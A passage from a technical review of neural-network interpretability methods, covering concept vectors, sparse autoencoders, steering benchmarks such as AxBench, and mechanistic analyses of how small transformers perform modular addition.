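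It's also unclear whether the players learned the concepts or just looked harder for strange moves after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it matters less for top players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group could settle the question by studying solutions for one concept and then solving puzzles on another. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

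One concept shows how hard these ideas are to name. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the second four. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it is perhaps not clear exactly what the examples have in common, and they describe the concept only loosely, in terms of better-placed pieces and long-term sacrifices.

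### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that such concepts need new words. (Kim, TCAV's first author, also worked on both AlphaZero studies.) Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. Researchers who find a neuron that responds to positive film reviews and call it a "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the network's concept may differ from the human one.

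To show how this could work, they add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, and they adjust only the new word's list, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contain it. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

Two of the three experiments teach the model a human concept. In one, the language model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

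In the remaining experiment, which works in the opposite direction, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on answers that Gemma had rated good or bad. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this new sense, but refused when asked for one that was "extremely not" good, saying the recipe might be unsafe. On average, it rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. People can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but only by reading the answers and describing the pattern in ordinary words.

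In their proposal, Hewitt and colleagues accept much of the criticism of concept-sensitivity methods. They describe probes as tools for communicating concepts that people already know. If they are right about how much machine concepts differ from human ones, collecting more labels won't close the gap, and even a successful probe may have a misleading name. They also say that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model does. They judge a word by whether people can use it to get the answers they want.

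They don't accept the complaint about components, though. In their view, a complete map of a network's parts would become unmanageable as networks grow, and still would not amount to understanding. Their example is the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists have mapped in full without being able to explain how it works. This objection is fair against a bare wiring diagram, but weaker against an account that also gives the role of each part, which is what mechanistic researchers want.

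### How a network computes a concept nobody has named

The chess experiments answer one part of the criticism, because an analyst can find a vector without first thinking of a concept or labelling examples of it. Sparse autoencoders also start without labels. But in their teaching experiments, Schut and colleagues used the vector only to select positions. The student network and the grandmasters then learned from AlphaZero's moves in those positions. They could have improved just as much if AlphaZero's later layers didn't use the vector, as long as the selected positions had something in common. Testing whether AlphaZero uses the concept behind the provoked pawn move would require removing that direction from the activations and checking whether the network still favours the bishop move.

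Even if the move disappeared, the experiment would not show how earlier layers detect that a pawn move will expose a king, or how later layers use this to choose a move. The network's design gives a small example of what an explanation of this kind might include. Each of its basic steps combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to detect a bishop's attack across the board, as McGrath and colleagues point out. This explains why a probe can detect nearby captures in earlier layers than distant ones. Nobody has given a comparable explanation of the concepts that the grandmasters studied.

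## From a few labelled concepts to large feature dictionaries

McGrath and colleagues could test more than a hundred chess concepts because each had a formula that a program could apply to as many positions as they wanted. Most concepts have no formula and need their own labelled examples, which is why Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that TCAV scales easily. For each new concept, somebody has to label the examples, a computer has to calculate vectors and scores, and a person has to read the results and decide what they mean. Recent work has greatly reduced the effort of labelling and computing but has done little to reduce the effort of interpreting the results.

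### Computing vectors and scores

TCAV trains a new classifier for every concept, layer and set of random pictures. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) replace the classifier with two averages. They take the average activation of the concept pictures, μ_c, and subtract the average of all the pictures. If there are as many random pictures, with average μ_r, as concept pictures, the vector is

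μ_c − (μ_c + μ_r)/2 = (μ_c − μ_r)/2

This has the same direction as the difference of averages that Pahde and colleagues recommended for other reasons. Here are some of the average times for one vector:

| Network | Numbers in a layer (average) | Linear classifier | FastCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 206,169 | 44.7 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| ResNet50 | 341,197 | 135.4 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
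| EVA-02-L/14 | 899,653 | 301.6 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| RegNetY | 1,869,479 | stopped after four days in total | 8.2 seconds |

Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV is on average 46.4 times, and at most 63.6 times, faster than the classifier. The times in the table give ratios above 100 for the first two networks, so the paper must have calculated its figures differently. FastCAV's vectors separated concept pictures from random ones about as accurately as the classifier's. They also changed less when the random pictures changed, with an average cosine similarity between repeated vectors of 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the classifier.

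The two kinds of vector had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90, which means they pointed 26 to 36 degrees apart. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that they coincide under certain conditions, including equal noise in all directions. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, that condition failed and the classifier's vector had the wrong sign. Switching to FastCAV may therefore change the scores, though Pahde and colleagues' results suggest that the new ones will more often be right.

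Suppose an analyst wants vectors for NetDissect's 1,197 concepts in one layer of ResNet50, with 30 random sets each. At the average times above, the 35,910 vectors would take 56 days with a classifier and 11 hours with FastCAV. But FastCAV does not shorten the labelling. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 example pictures per concept, or 71,820 in all, which would take a person about 100 hours to label at five seconds each.

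FastCAV speeds up only the computation of concept vectors. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) aims to speed up the computation of sensitivities too. It uses the second-to-last layer, where in many networks only a linear step remains before the logits. In those networks, as noted for ResNet18, the gradient of a class's logit at that layer is the same for every picture. One dot product therefore gives the sensitivity for the whole class, and any single vector has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1.

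Aslam and colleagues propose using this result in place of the scores of the last few layers before it, which cut the total running time by 12.5% to 31.9%. The modest saving suggests that most of the time goes into processing the concept pictures and training the vectors. The saving should grow with the number of pictures in the class.

The stand-in also has to match the scores it replaces. Aslam and colleagues measure agreement as one minus the average gap between two layers' TCAV scores. For ResNet50 on three smaller datasets, agreement over the five preceding layers was 0.65 to 1.00. On ImageNet, with the difference of averages, it fell from 1.00 for the nearest layer to 0.24 for the fifth. An agreement of 0.24 means an average gap of 0.76, so the two layers' scores mostly supported opposite conclusions. Training a classifier instead raised agreement for the fifth layer only to 0.44. E-TCAV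 is therefore a reasonable shortcut near the output of a network, but anyone studying earlier layers has to test them directly.

Faster computing makes some new experiments practical. Schmalwasser and colleagues followed texture concepts through the whole training of a ResNet50, using 100 random sets after each pass through the data. But a person still has to notice odd scores and work out what caused them. For example, the team found that "striped" scored as important for ladybugs, which have no stripes, in GoogLeNet's later layers. The team suspects that the blades of grass in many ladybug pictures are responsible, but someone would still have to test that explanation.

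### Labels written by a model

Labelling can also be automated, sometimes by using labels that already exist in another form. For chest X-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues used software that finds mentions of medical concepts in the radiologists' written reports, so nobody had to label the pictures again.

For text, a language model can write the examples. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) start from a short description of a concept, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". GPT-4o-mini then writes 72 answers to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each one. The set also includes 72 answers without the concept. The examples cost about $0.008 per concept, or about $128 for 16,000 concepts, and Wu and colleagues produced vectors for a list of that size.

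They also tried to make vectors for new concepts without examples. They used the vectors they already had to train a language model to turn a description into a vector. For 500 concepts it had not seen, the generated vectors detected the concept almost as well as vectors made from examples. The generated vectors were worse at steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. In the smaller of two models, they scored 0.415 for steering on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.509 for vectors made from examples.

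Anthropic's work on persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to character traits such as sycophancy, without human labels. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out. The researchers run the model they are studying under both kinds of instruction and subtract one average activation from the other.

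For text, concepts therefore no longer need hand-made sets of examples, but the choice of examples still defines the concept. If a language model writes them, the vector for "sycophancy" depends on how that model portrays sycophancy, and the examples can all share the same bias. A person should at least read a sample of them.

### Starting from the network instead of from a list

An analyst who can't think of the right concept can't test for it, even if labels are free. Researchers have tried to get around this for as long as TCAV has existed. Network Dissection (NetDissect, 2017) finds the regions of many pictures where a neuron is most active, then labels the neuron with the object, part, texture or material that best overlaps those regions. The analyst doesn't have to choose a concept for each test, but people must label the whole collection of pictures beforehand, and a neuron that responds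 to something they didn't label gets a poor label or none.

ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the list. As Schmalwasser and colleagues describe it, ACE cuts the pictures of one class into segments at several sizes, groups similar segments, discards poor groups, and ranks the rest by TCAV score. For the lionfish class, one of the top groups consists of stripy patches. A person still has to look at each group and say what it shows. The concept must also fit into a segment, which is a likely reason a method of this kind failed to find the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

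A single neuron is often a poor unit to label, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that involves many neurons. If this explanation is right, the better units to label are a large set of directions, and sparse autoencoders are the most common way to find them.

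### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a layer has only two numbers but has to represent three properties, with these directions:

| Property | Direction |
|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) |
| Mane | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Spots | (−0.5, −0.87) |

A picture with strong stripes and nothing else has the activation (2, 0). The encoder, the first half of a sparse autoencoder, takes the dot product of this activation with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, (2, 0, 0), is the sparse code, which has one number for each feature in the dictionary, most of them zero. The decoder, the second half, multiplies each direction by its number in the code and adds the products. Here the sum is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), the original activation.

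Nobody tells a real autoencoder what the directions are. It starts with random weights, and training adjusts them to reduce

reconstruction error + λ × (size of the numbers in the sparse code)

The first term makes the decoder's output match the activation. Without the second term, many codes would do equally well. For example, the code (3, 1, 1) also decodes to (2, 0), because the three directions add up to zero. But its numbers add up to 5 instead of 2, so the second term favours the code that uses stripes alone.

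The trick works only if few properties occur together. A picture with both stripes and a mane, each at strength 1, has the activation (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the right features are on, but the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which is only half the original activation. Real autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the activation, and the feature labels don't describe what the missing part contains.

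*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the method to a network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature layer represents each of 49 regions of a picture with 768 numbers. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on these activations. On new pictures, its reconstructions accounted for 99.78% of the variance in the activations. This figure alone is weak evidence of success, because enough meaningless directions could reconstruct the activations equally well, though nearly all of them would generally have to be active at once.

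Sharma labelled each feature afterwards by looking at the 50 regions that activated it most. One feature responded to the struts between a biplane's wings and another to the windows of commercial airliners. Others responded to more than one part. One mostly picked out the fairings under the wings but also various parts of the fuselage, and another responded to rear landing gear and sometimes engines, only on the Boeing 737. Because the labels are based on the strongest activations, they may not describe what a feature does when it is weakly active.

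Sharma then tested eight of the features by setting each to zero, decoding the result and passing it to the rest of the network. Decoding alone changes the activation slightly, so Sharma also ran the network with no feature removed and with a random feature removed for comparison. Overall, Sharma found that the features are partly interpretable and relevant to the class, but that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several features and regions. This single-author study covered only one network, and Sharma chose the eight features because they looked meaningful.

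### What a larger dictionary costs

Researchers have built much larger dictionaries for language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated answers. No analyst would have listed 34 million concepts, so these dictionaries clearly cover more concepts than TCAV.

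A person who spent one minute on each of 34 million features would need about 280 working years. Sharma inspected 100 of 8,192 features. In practice, language models write most of the labels, and people search them for what interests them. An engineer who doesn't suspect hospital tags wouldn't search for them, though she might find the hospital tag feature by ranking all the features by their effect on the output.

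She could do this with TCAV's own formula. The dot product of a feature's direction with the gradient gives the network's sensitivity to that feature, and the same gradient works for every feature in the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder supplies concept vectors without labels and without changing the sensitivity test. The hospital tag would appear as a numbered feature with a high score, and she would have to work out what it stood for.

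De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, show how much labelling can remain after a sparse autoencoder has found features. They use the features as a source of concepts for a network that first predicts named concepts and then uses only those to choose a class. To name a feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten pictures that activate it strongly and ten that don't. They call the resulting name "only a hypothesis", so they don't rely on the feature itself. Instead, they have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 pictures, then train a new detector on these labels.

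They keep the dictionary to at most four times the size of the layer because labelling a larger one would take too much computing. Earlier work went up to 256 times. For a layer with 2,048 numbers, four times the size means 8,192 features and up to 8 million yes-or-no labels, before they remove duplicates and rarely active features. They remove rare features as long as the network's performance hardly drops. This is sensible for their purpose, but it could also remove the feature for an artefact that appears in very few pictures.

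### Do the features match what people see?

Training rewards a code for being accurate and sparse, whether or not it is meaningful. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dictionary can have many features, nearly perpendicular directions and few active features per image without matching any concept that people would recognise. Researchers who work on images still often judge dictionaries by these properties.

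Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a more direct test from work on language models. They divide pictures into patches and use a model to caption each one. They then give a language model the patch captions and activations from five pictures that strongly activate a feature, and it generates an explanation of the feature. A language model then predicts the patch activations for five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones, using only the explanation and the new pictures' captions. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

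This score was checked in a study with people, then compared with the usual measures on three image datasets and several networks. The usual measures did not correlate with each other or with the new score. A developer who picks the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error therefore has no reason to expect the most understandable features.

The new score also has limits. A feature for a subtle texture may score badly because the captions don't mention it, even if a person would see the pattern at once. Five of the ten test pictures are chosen for strong activation and five at random, so a rough explanation may be enough to tell the two groups apart. A more secure test would use pictures with one known concept changed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a collection of bird pictures of this kind, but it was designed for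 networks that predict named concepts, so there is still a gap in testing sparse autoencoders on complex pictures.

### AxBench: dictionaries against labelled vectors

For language models, AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, compares sparse autoencoders directly with methods that use labelled examples. It covers the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, it uses 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for these models. This gave the autoencoders an advantage, because each concept was already the label of one of their features.

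In the detection task, a method has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately made difficult by using a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers add αw to its activations, where w is the concept's vector and α is the strength. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. If any rating is 0, the final score is 0, so an answer that repeatedly mentions the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. Wu and colleagues used half of the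 instructions to choose the strength and the other half to measure the score.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | Asks the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
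| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | Takes the feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model's activations | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make texts with the concept likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Finds the main direction among differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
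| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | Takes the feature with the concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | Finds the direction of greatest variation | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT | Trains small changes to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |

(Retraining all the weights scored 0.676 for steering, but Wu and colleagues tried this only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.)

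The sparse autoencoders detected concepts poorly mostly because of how their features were labelled. When Wu and colleagues used their labelled examples to pick the features, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same dictionary. The dictionary contained a suitable feature for most concepts, but it often wasn't the one labelled with the concept's name. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. An analyst who searches a dictionary by label can therefore easily pick the wrong feature, and needs labelled examples to find out.

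The detection scores are also weaker evidence about the model than they seem, because counting words scored 0.914 without using the model's internals. A method can therefore do well on these texts by detecting words that GPT-4o-mini tends to use with a concept. The differences among the top seven methods are also small.

The methods differ much more clearly in steering than in detection. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but worse than the sparse autoencoder at steering. This fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that a classifier's vector can detect a concept well and still point in the wrong direction. For the autoencoder, choosing the feature that best detected a concept did not improve steering.

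The difference of averages steered better than the sparse autoencoder, though not for every concept. It won 58.7% of direct comparisons on average, according to the paper's table, with ties counted as half (the text gives 61.6%). Prompting did far better than both, and the gap grew with model size. Prompting's advantage matters for controlling a model but not for explaining it, because asking a model to mention baseball produces no vector and reveals nothing about how the model represents baseball.

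Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025. In its tests on detecting harmful requests, ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of requests missing from the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

### Better labels for the same features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was too hard on sparse autoencoders because it relied on the published labels for their features. They relabelled the features of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma using posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. For each feature, they measured the share of words in a post on which the feature is active, and looked for the tag that this share predicts best. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with little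 effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

With these labels, features from several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, where it scored around 0.6 on this model, but not as well as prompting. Steered answers included the intended topic nearly as often as prompted ones. Skipping the step that checks a feature's effect on the output made little difference. Features whose activity matched a tag therefore usually also pushed the model towards that topic, which correlation alone does not guarantee.

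The results aren't directly comparable with AxBench's, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested the 50 best matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 features, while AxBench tested a sample of concepts regardless of how well the features fitted them. Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts were also popular topics such as baseball, and prompting also did better on these. Their study shows that some features steer well if someone labels them carefully, but not that a user who needs a particular concept will find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen note that a dictionary's features may not be exhaustive.

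Their method also needs tagged posts, so it relies on labelled data again, as do AxBench's improved detection and De Santis and colleagues' new detectors. In all three, the researchers got candidates from a dictionary without using labels, then used labels to find out which ones to trust.

Feature dictionaries also help methods that start from labelled concepts. Wu and colleagues recommend labelled vectors as an alternative to sparse autoencoders that takes less computation, and they can add a new concept to their collection without retraining the rest. But they took their 16,000 concepts from the autoencoders' own labels, a list that someone would otherwise have had to write. If an auditor already knows that she wants to test for gender, a difference of averages takes less computation than a search through a dictionary and on present evidence usually works better. But a dictionary is one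 of the few methods that could reveal tags to an engineer who has never thought of them.

### What successful steering is evidence for

Jørgensen and Hansen steer by setting a feature to a chosen value. In the layer with stripes, mane and spots, the activation (0.5, 0.87) has the code (0.5, 0.5, 0) and leaves an error of (0.25, 0.44). If we set stripes to 3, the decoder returns (2.75, 0.43), and adding the error back gives (3, 0.87), which is the original activation plus 2.5 × (1, 0). Setting a feature is therefore the same as adding a multiple of its direction, as with a concept vector. In both cases, the result means that the later layers respond to a push in this direction.

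Such a test intervenes on the model, so it provides better evidence than detection does that a direction can influence the output. It also guards against some wrong labels. If a feature seems to stand for baseball only because of some peculiarity in the collection of posts, pushing it is unlikely to make the model write about baseball.

A direction can influence the output even if the model doesn't normally use it. Suppose a layer computes a₁, which measures stripes, and a₂, which is zero for every real picture. The zebra logit is a₁ + 5a₂. Adding 1 to a₂ raises the logit by 5, while adding 1 to a₁ raises it by 1, so a₂ looks like the better zebra direction. But in real pictures the logit comes entirely from a₁, so setting a₁ to zero makes the logit zero, while setting a₂ to zero changes nothing. Strong steering in a language model can similarly produce activations that no ordinary text would.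 Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made every method's answers follow the instructions less well, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage".

Removing a direction is therefore a better test of whether the network relies on it for a given input, though the network may have a substitute. Neither test identifies the mechanism, because neither shows which earlier components activate the baseball feature when a user mentions a pitcher, or which later ones use it. The same information is missing for every feature in a dictionary of 34 million, unless researchers trace how the features affect one another and join them into circuits.

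## Addition: what an explanation in terms of components adds

Addition is a good task for comparing a sensitivity score with a circuit that researchers have traced from input to output. The right answers are known, and researchers can easily list concepts that a network might use, such as whether a number is even or whether a sum needs a carry. They can then check whether the network uses any of these concepts.

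### Equal scores from different parts

Suppose a layer computes two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and let s = a₁ + a₂. Network A outputs s directly. Network B passes s through two more neurons and subtracts one from the other:

output = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s)

The two networks always give the same output. ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. If s is 3, the two neurons compute 3 and 0, and the output is 3. If s is −2, they compute 0 and 2, and the output is −2.

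The gradient of the output is (1, 1) in both networks, except at s = 0, where most software takes the slope of ReLU to be zero and so gives a gradient of zero for network B. Every TCAV score at this layer is therefore the same in both networks, as it was for the two networks that multiplied a₁ by a₂ in different ways.

The difference shows up when somebody changes the network. Here is what happens if an engineer removes network B's second neuron to save computing time:

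| s | Network A | Network B | Network B without its second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

If the engineer tests the smaller network only on positive sums, she will see no change. Someone who knew what each neuron does could have predicted that the network would fail on negative sums. She could calculate sensitivities in network B's later layer, where the gradient is (1, −1), and see that its two neurons push the output in opposite directions. But she would then be examining the later components one by one, as the mechanistic account of explanation requires.

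### One neuron or many

A TCAV score also doesn't show how a concept is spread over a layer's neurons. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, the vector for "striped" was (1, 0), and a picture with the activation (3, 1) had the gradient (1, 3). The sensitivity was 1, which doesn't show that only one neuron carried stripes.

Now rotate the layer's coordinates by 45 degrees and adjust the calculations on either side so that the network still computes the same function. The vector becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the gradient becomes (−1.41, 2.83). Both neurons now carry stripes, but the sensitivity is the same, apart from rounding:

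0.71 × (−1.41) + 0.71 × 2.83 ≈ 1

The rotation turns the gradient and the vector together, so their lengths and the angle between them stay the same. This holds for every picture and for layers of any size, so the TCAV score can't change.

The vector's coordinates do differ between the two cases: they are (1, 0) in one and (0.71, 0.71) in the other. If the probe found the right direction, an analyst can use them to see how the concept is spread out. A sparse probe, like those for AlphaZero, could make a concept look more concentrated than it is.

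Many neurons have more than one role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single attention heads also do. Some work suggests that one representation can span several layers. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing the proposals. Researchers have carried out all three for a small network that adds.

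### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. A clock face works the same way with 12 in place of 113, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network's four attention heads move information between positions in the input, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

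A person would add the numbers, check whether the total reaches 113, and subtract if it does. The network learned a different method:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113. If k is 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once. If k is 14, they go round 14 times.
2. Its attention heads and neurons multiply the coordinates of the two points to get the point for the sum. For example, cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb.
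3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results to get the logit for c.

One circle would not be enough to pick out the correct answer clearly. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. If all five circles count equally, the same wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct answer totals 5.

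Nanda and colleagues found much of this algorithm in the weights. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five values of k. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. The formula in step 2 accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity along each direction. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to a single value of k, so in this network the parts of the algorithm match individual neurons fairly well.

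They then tested the explanation by changing the network. The loss in this table measures how little probability the network assigns to the correct answer, so lower is better. Assigning all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
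| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the directions makes the network perform worse than uniform guessing, so the network needs them. Keeping only these directions doesn't hurt performance, so the network needs almost nothing else at that point in its computation. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a single ablation, which can miss a substitute elsewhere in the network.

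### A list of school concepts

An analyst who wanted to use TCAV on this network would probably start with concepts from school arithmetic, which the five circles hardly represent. The formulas for the circles imply that a linear probe using only their ten coordinates could account for about 1% of the variance in whether a number is even and about 0.2% in whether it is greater than 56. The circles represent the concept "the total reaches 113" no better. Totals of 5 and 118 fall on the same point of every circle, so the network doesn't need to compute whether to subtract 113.

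Once researchers know the algorithm, they can treat "cos w(a + b) with k = 14" as a concept. A program could label every pair of numbers with its value, as with the chess formulas, and a linear probe would find its direction. Concept-based methods could have confirmed this part of the algorithm, but an analyst would have had to think of the concept first. Sharkey and colleagues use this network as an example of a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

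Knowing the mechanism also helped to explain how the network learned. At first it memorised the training pairs and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement, called grokking, looks sudden. To find out when the circle method had formed, Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from the logits at each stage of training and measured how much worse the network did on the training pairs. This drop in performance began to grow after about 1,400 passes. The circle method was therefore developing for thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs improved.

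They could make this measurement only because they had already analysed the finished network and knew which frequencies to remove. They say they still can't predict when such a jump will happen.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Their standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. Another network, with attention heads fixed to give every position the same weight whatever the input, learned a method they call the Pizza.

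The Pizza method also places both numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them instead of multiplying coordinates. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 1, of 11 and 2, and of 10 and 3 all lie in the same direction from the centre, halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction. All four pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line, so the network can find the answer from the line.

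The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formulas for the logits show the same weakness:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of a circle. The Pizza network compensates by using several circles, so numbers that are nearly opposite on one are closer together on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three. The Clock network was always right with three.

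Zhong and colleagues told the two methods apart partly by comparing the gradients of a logit with respect to the two numbers' representations. In the Clock, the network multiplies the representations, so the gradient for one number depends on the other, and the two gradients usually differ. In the Pizza, the network averages the representations, so changing either one has the same effect. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs of numbers that are the same distance apart, as a share of how much it varies overall. This share should be low for the Pizza, because its logits depend on the distance between the numbers.

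| Measure | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the two gradients | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Variation among pairs the same distance apart | 0.85 | 0.17 |

A sensitivity test can therefore help identify a mechanism, but only if we have first worked out what result each candidate would produce, and only if the candidates compute different functions. The Clock and Pizza formulas give different functions, but networks A and B compute the same one, so no gradient at the layer they share could distinguish them.

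The similar gradients are also weaker evidence for the Pizza than they look, because a network whose attention heads give both positions the same weight treats the two numbers almost symmetrically whatever it does next. Zhong and colleagues use the gradients mainly to rule out the Clock and treat the pattern in the logits as decisive. They also fitted both formulas to the Pizza network's logits, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%.

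### How many mechanisms there are

Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, represented numbers as clean circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues leave detailed analysis of these networks to later work. Even for this very simple task, we may learn little about how one network works from a complete explanation of another.

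Researchers can also disagree about whether two mechanisms are different. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. With this theorem, one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

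Since 59 is prime, the networks can't split the problem into exact remainders like this. But a neuron with k = 15 responds strongly at numbers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so if it responds to 20, it also responds to 16 and 24. One group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups with different spacings single out one of them. The Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm at this level of detail, but they differ in what each neuron multiplies or averages. Repairing a neuron requires the more detailed description, while the abstract one is more useful for predicting what a newly trained network will learn.

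### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

These small networks only do addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method and the addition experiments in more detail.

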